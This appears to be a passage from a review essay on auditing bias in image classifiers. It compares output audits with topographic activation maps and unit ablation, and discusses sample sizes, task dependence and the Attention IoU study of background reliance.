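Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, and that tests of a network's output cannot find such a problem. But the results fit equally well with a network that detects the text and doesn't use it for the diagnosis. Checking whether the diagnosis changes when the text is painted over would help distinguish these explanations, but they report only how painting over it affected the head's attention. Checking the diagnosis requires only the network's output, so the case against output tests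 is weaker than they suggest.

### Comparison with output audits

An output audit counts a system's errors for each group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in *Gender Shades*. It measures decisions directly and does not require access to the network's activations, so outsiders can audit commercial products.

| | Output audit | Topographic map | Switching units off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Answers | Activations | Activations, and the ability to change them |
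| Labels needed | Groups and correct answers | Groups | Groups and correct answers |
| Main blind spot | Causes of the errors | Whether decisions use the difference | Information that other units also carry |

The main difficulty in an audit is getting enough labelled images. If the true error rates of two groups are 10% and 15%, a test with 200 images per group could easily miss the difference, because the standard error of the difference is 3.3 percentage points. With 1,000 images per group, it falls to 1.5 points, but groups defined by a combination of attributes often have too few images for a test of that size.

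An audit's results also apply only to the task and the kinds of images it tested. Ramos and colleagues compared 29 CLIP models and found that the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias across a whole dataset had the highest bias on photographs of guitars. A good result on portraits may therefore not hold for other pictures of people. Maps have the same limitation because they also depend on the photographs researchers choose.

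Audits do not explain the errors they find. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that often misclassifies land birds when they appear over water. The network might rely on the whole background or on one object in it, such as a boat. It might also focus on the bird but fail to recognise it because the land birds over water are in flight. All three faults could produce the same error rates but need different remedies.

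Serianni and colleagues distinguish them by measuring how much the image areas that influence an answer overlap with the bird. They trained networks on pictures in which between 50% and 100% of the birds had the matching background. As that share rose, the overlap score fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy for the group the networks classified worst fell from 0.81 to 0.21. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) describes this worst-group accuracy as the standard measure of reliance on misleading cues. The overlap score fell by 42% and the accuracy by 74%, so the two did not fall in proportion, contrary to the researchers' claim. The overlap score shows whether the areas that influence an answer are on the bird, but not which colour or texture the network responds to there.

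Topographic maps do not provide even that information about location, so a developer cannot use them to tell the three faults apart without also investigating what the units detect. The maps are more useful when a developer is choosing a pretrained network and does not yet have a task or any decisions to audit. For example, if activations differed strongly between age bands, the developer would have reason to collect fine-tuning images in which age is unrelated to the correct answer, and to include enough people of every age in the later audit.

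Maps can also help when correct answers are slow or impossible to obtain. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot calculate all its error rates. A map can suggest which groups to examine first, although it cannot supply the missing outcomes. When a finished classifier and enough labelled images are available, an output audit is the better place to start. If the audit finds that the classifier performs worse for one group, researchers can map that group's correctly and wrongly classified images and switch off the regions where the two maps differ.
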